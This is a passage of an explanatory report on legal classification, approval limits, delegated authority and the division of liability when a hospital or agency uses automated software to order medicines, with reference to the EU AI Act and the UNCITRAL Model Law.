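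Point 5(a) is less clear about software that allocates scarce medicines. In draft examples from the European Commission, a system that allocates limited home-care hours among eligible people is high-risk because it affects their access to essential care. Software that ranked patients for a scarce cancer drug at a public hospital would probably be high-risk for the same reason. The draft excludes systems that assess claims from companies, because those systems don't evaluate individuals.

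A system like Sierra Leone's, which divides medicines among clinics, falls between these examples. It doesn't assess any individual, yet patients go without treatment if their clinic gets too little. Sierra Leone is outside the EU, but a European agency could use similar software. Point 5(a), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that evaluate people's eligibility "as well as to grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" services. Software that reduces a clinic's supply might be covered if the quoted words describe a separate use, but not if they only describe what follows from judging a person's eligibility. The Commission's examples fit the second reading better.

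It is also unclear whether systems that order supplies for emergency stockpiles are high-risk. The draft classifies software as high-risk if it predicts wildfires and also triggers the dispatch of emergency crews, but not if it only forecasts disasters. A system that orders rehydration salts when cholera cases rise seems closer to the forecasting software, unless it also sends out medical teams.

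The Commission's guidelines were still a draft in July 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance software. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final answer on what the Act means.

Adding a reviewer alone doesn't take a buyer's system out of the high-risk class because, under the draft, human involvement doesn't change what the system is for, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. Software that summarises records for an official who must also read them can qualify, but software that proposes a quantity for a reviewer to approve would have more difficulty, because the proposal is likely to shape the decision.

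### Approval limits and delegated authority

Purchasing rules are more likely than AI law to require a person's approval. Earlier examples include Britain's £100 million threshold for offers of protective equipment, the Global Fund's limit on price increases, and the $10,000 cap on simple card purchases at the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

Limits like these control spending and prevent fraud, so a buyer has to apply them in addition to any checks based on medical risk. An order for a cancer drug may need a director's signature even if every signal is normal.

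Spending-approval rules can also conflict with the methods for urgent orders. Suppose a hospital's finance committee must approve any purchase above $50,000, and the software proposes 100,000 vials for $1 million. Sending a first tranche of 4,000 vials for $40,000 would keep patients supplied, but it could look like splitting a purchase to avoid the committee. Releasing the whole order if the committee didn't respond in time would be worse, because the committee wouldn't have approved it. The hospital should have the committee authorise emergency tranches in advance, and count each one towards the value of the whole order.

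The committee probably cannot give the software its own legal authority to spend up to a limit. Deborah DeMott, who drafted the American Law Institute's standard restatement of agency law, argues that software described as an "agent" is not one in the legal sense. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, quotes her description of it as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". UNCITRAL's guide similarly describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own.

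On this view, an official can use software to exercise their own authority, but can't delegate authority to it as they could to a deputy. If a chief pharmacist may spend $50,000 a month on antibiotics, the software could place orders within that limit, and they would count as the pharmacist's. The written delegation should name the pharmacist, allow them to use software, and specify which products and quantities the software may order and from which suppliers. Some national rules may still require an official to consider each purchase personally.

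The buyer can't blame the software for exceeding the limit, because Article 10 of the Model Law provides that using an automated system doesn't excuse a party for breaking a rule. Under Article 5, a contract can't be rejected solely because no human reviewed it, but an order sent without a legally required approval could still be invalid under national law. A supplier that had already made the medicine would then have good reason to complain, so the supply contract should state any approval limits.

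### The agency, the reviewer and the vendor

The law mostly settles who answers to the supplier, which is normally the agency or hospital that placed the order. How the loss is then shared depends on the vendor's contract, employment rules and what each party could have prevented. A reasonable division for the order of 21,000 vials would be:

| | Should answer for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agency or hospital | The order, the limits, and the reviewers' time, training and information | It gave one reviewer more orders than they could check |
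| Reviewer | Checks they had the time, information and authority to make | They released the order although the screen showed 210 days' supply |
| Vendor | Faults in the software and promises in its contract | Its software put a number of vials in a field for boxes |

The Model Law does not change the hospital's claims against its vendor, so the hospital can recover only what its contract and national law allow. Suppose the vendor's contract caps its liability at $30,000. If the supplier won't take back the surplus, which cost $189,000, the hospital loses at least $159,000 even if the vendor was entirely at fault. A hospital should compare that cap with the largest order the software can send by itself, and either raise the cap or limit the software to smaller orders.

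Outsourcing can change who is responsible for oversight. The AI Act calls the organisation that uses a system its "deployer". Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) describes Commission guidelines on a different part of the Act. Under those guidelines, the deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control. An agency that chose a vendor's ordering software and set its limits would probably be the deployer. If the agency instead hired a purchasing agent that decided on its own to use AI, the purchasing agent would probably be the deployer.

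Naming a reviewer can also make the assignment of responsibility less fair. As described earlier, Green objects that human oversight lets agencies and vendors avoid blame when faulty software does harm. A pharmacist who has to clear hundreds of orders, seeing only a quantity and a price for each, can't prevent most errors but has signed every order. After a costly mistake, that signature is easier to find than the decision to employ only one reviewer, which may be in a budget from two years before.

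Article 26 of the AI Act partly addresses this objection by making the organisation responsible for ensuring that its overseers are competent and supported. However, it sets no minimum time for a decision and probably doesn't apply to ordinary medicine buying. Removing the reviewer's name would not help much either, because somebody needs clear authority to stop an order.

A hospital can keep a record of what the reviewer saw, how long they had and how many other orders were waiting. An investigator could then tell whether a careful person would have caught a mistake. Reviewers should also be able to mark an order "not checked" without being punished, so that the timeout rule applies and nobody thinks the order was approved. If reviewers do this often, the manager who sets their workload should have to explain why.
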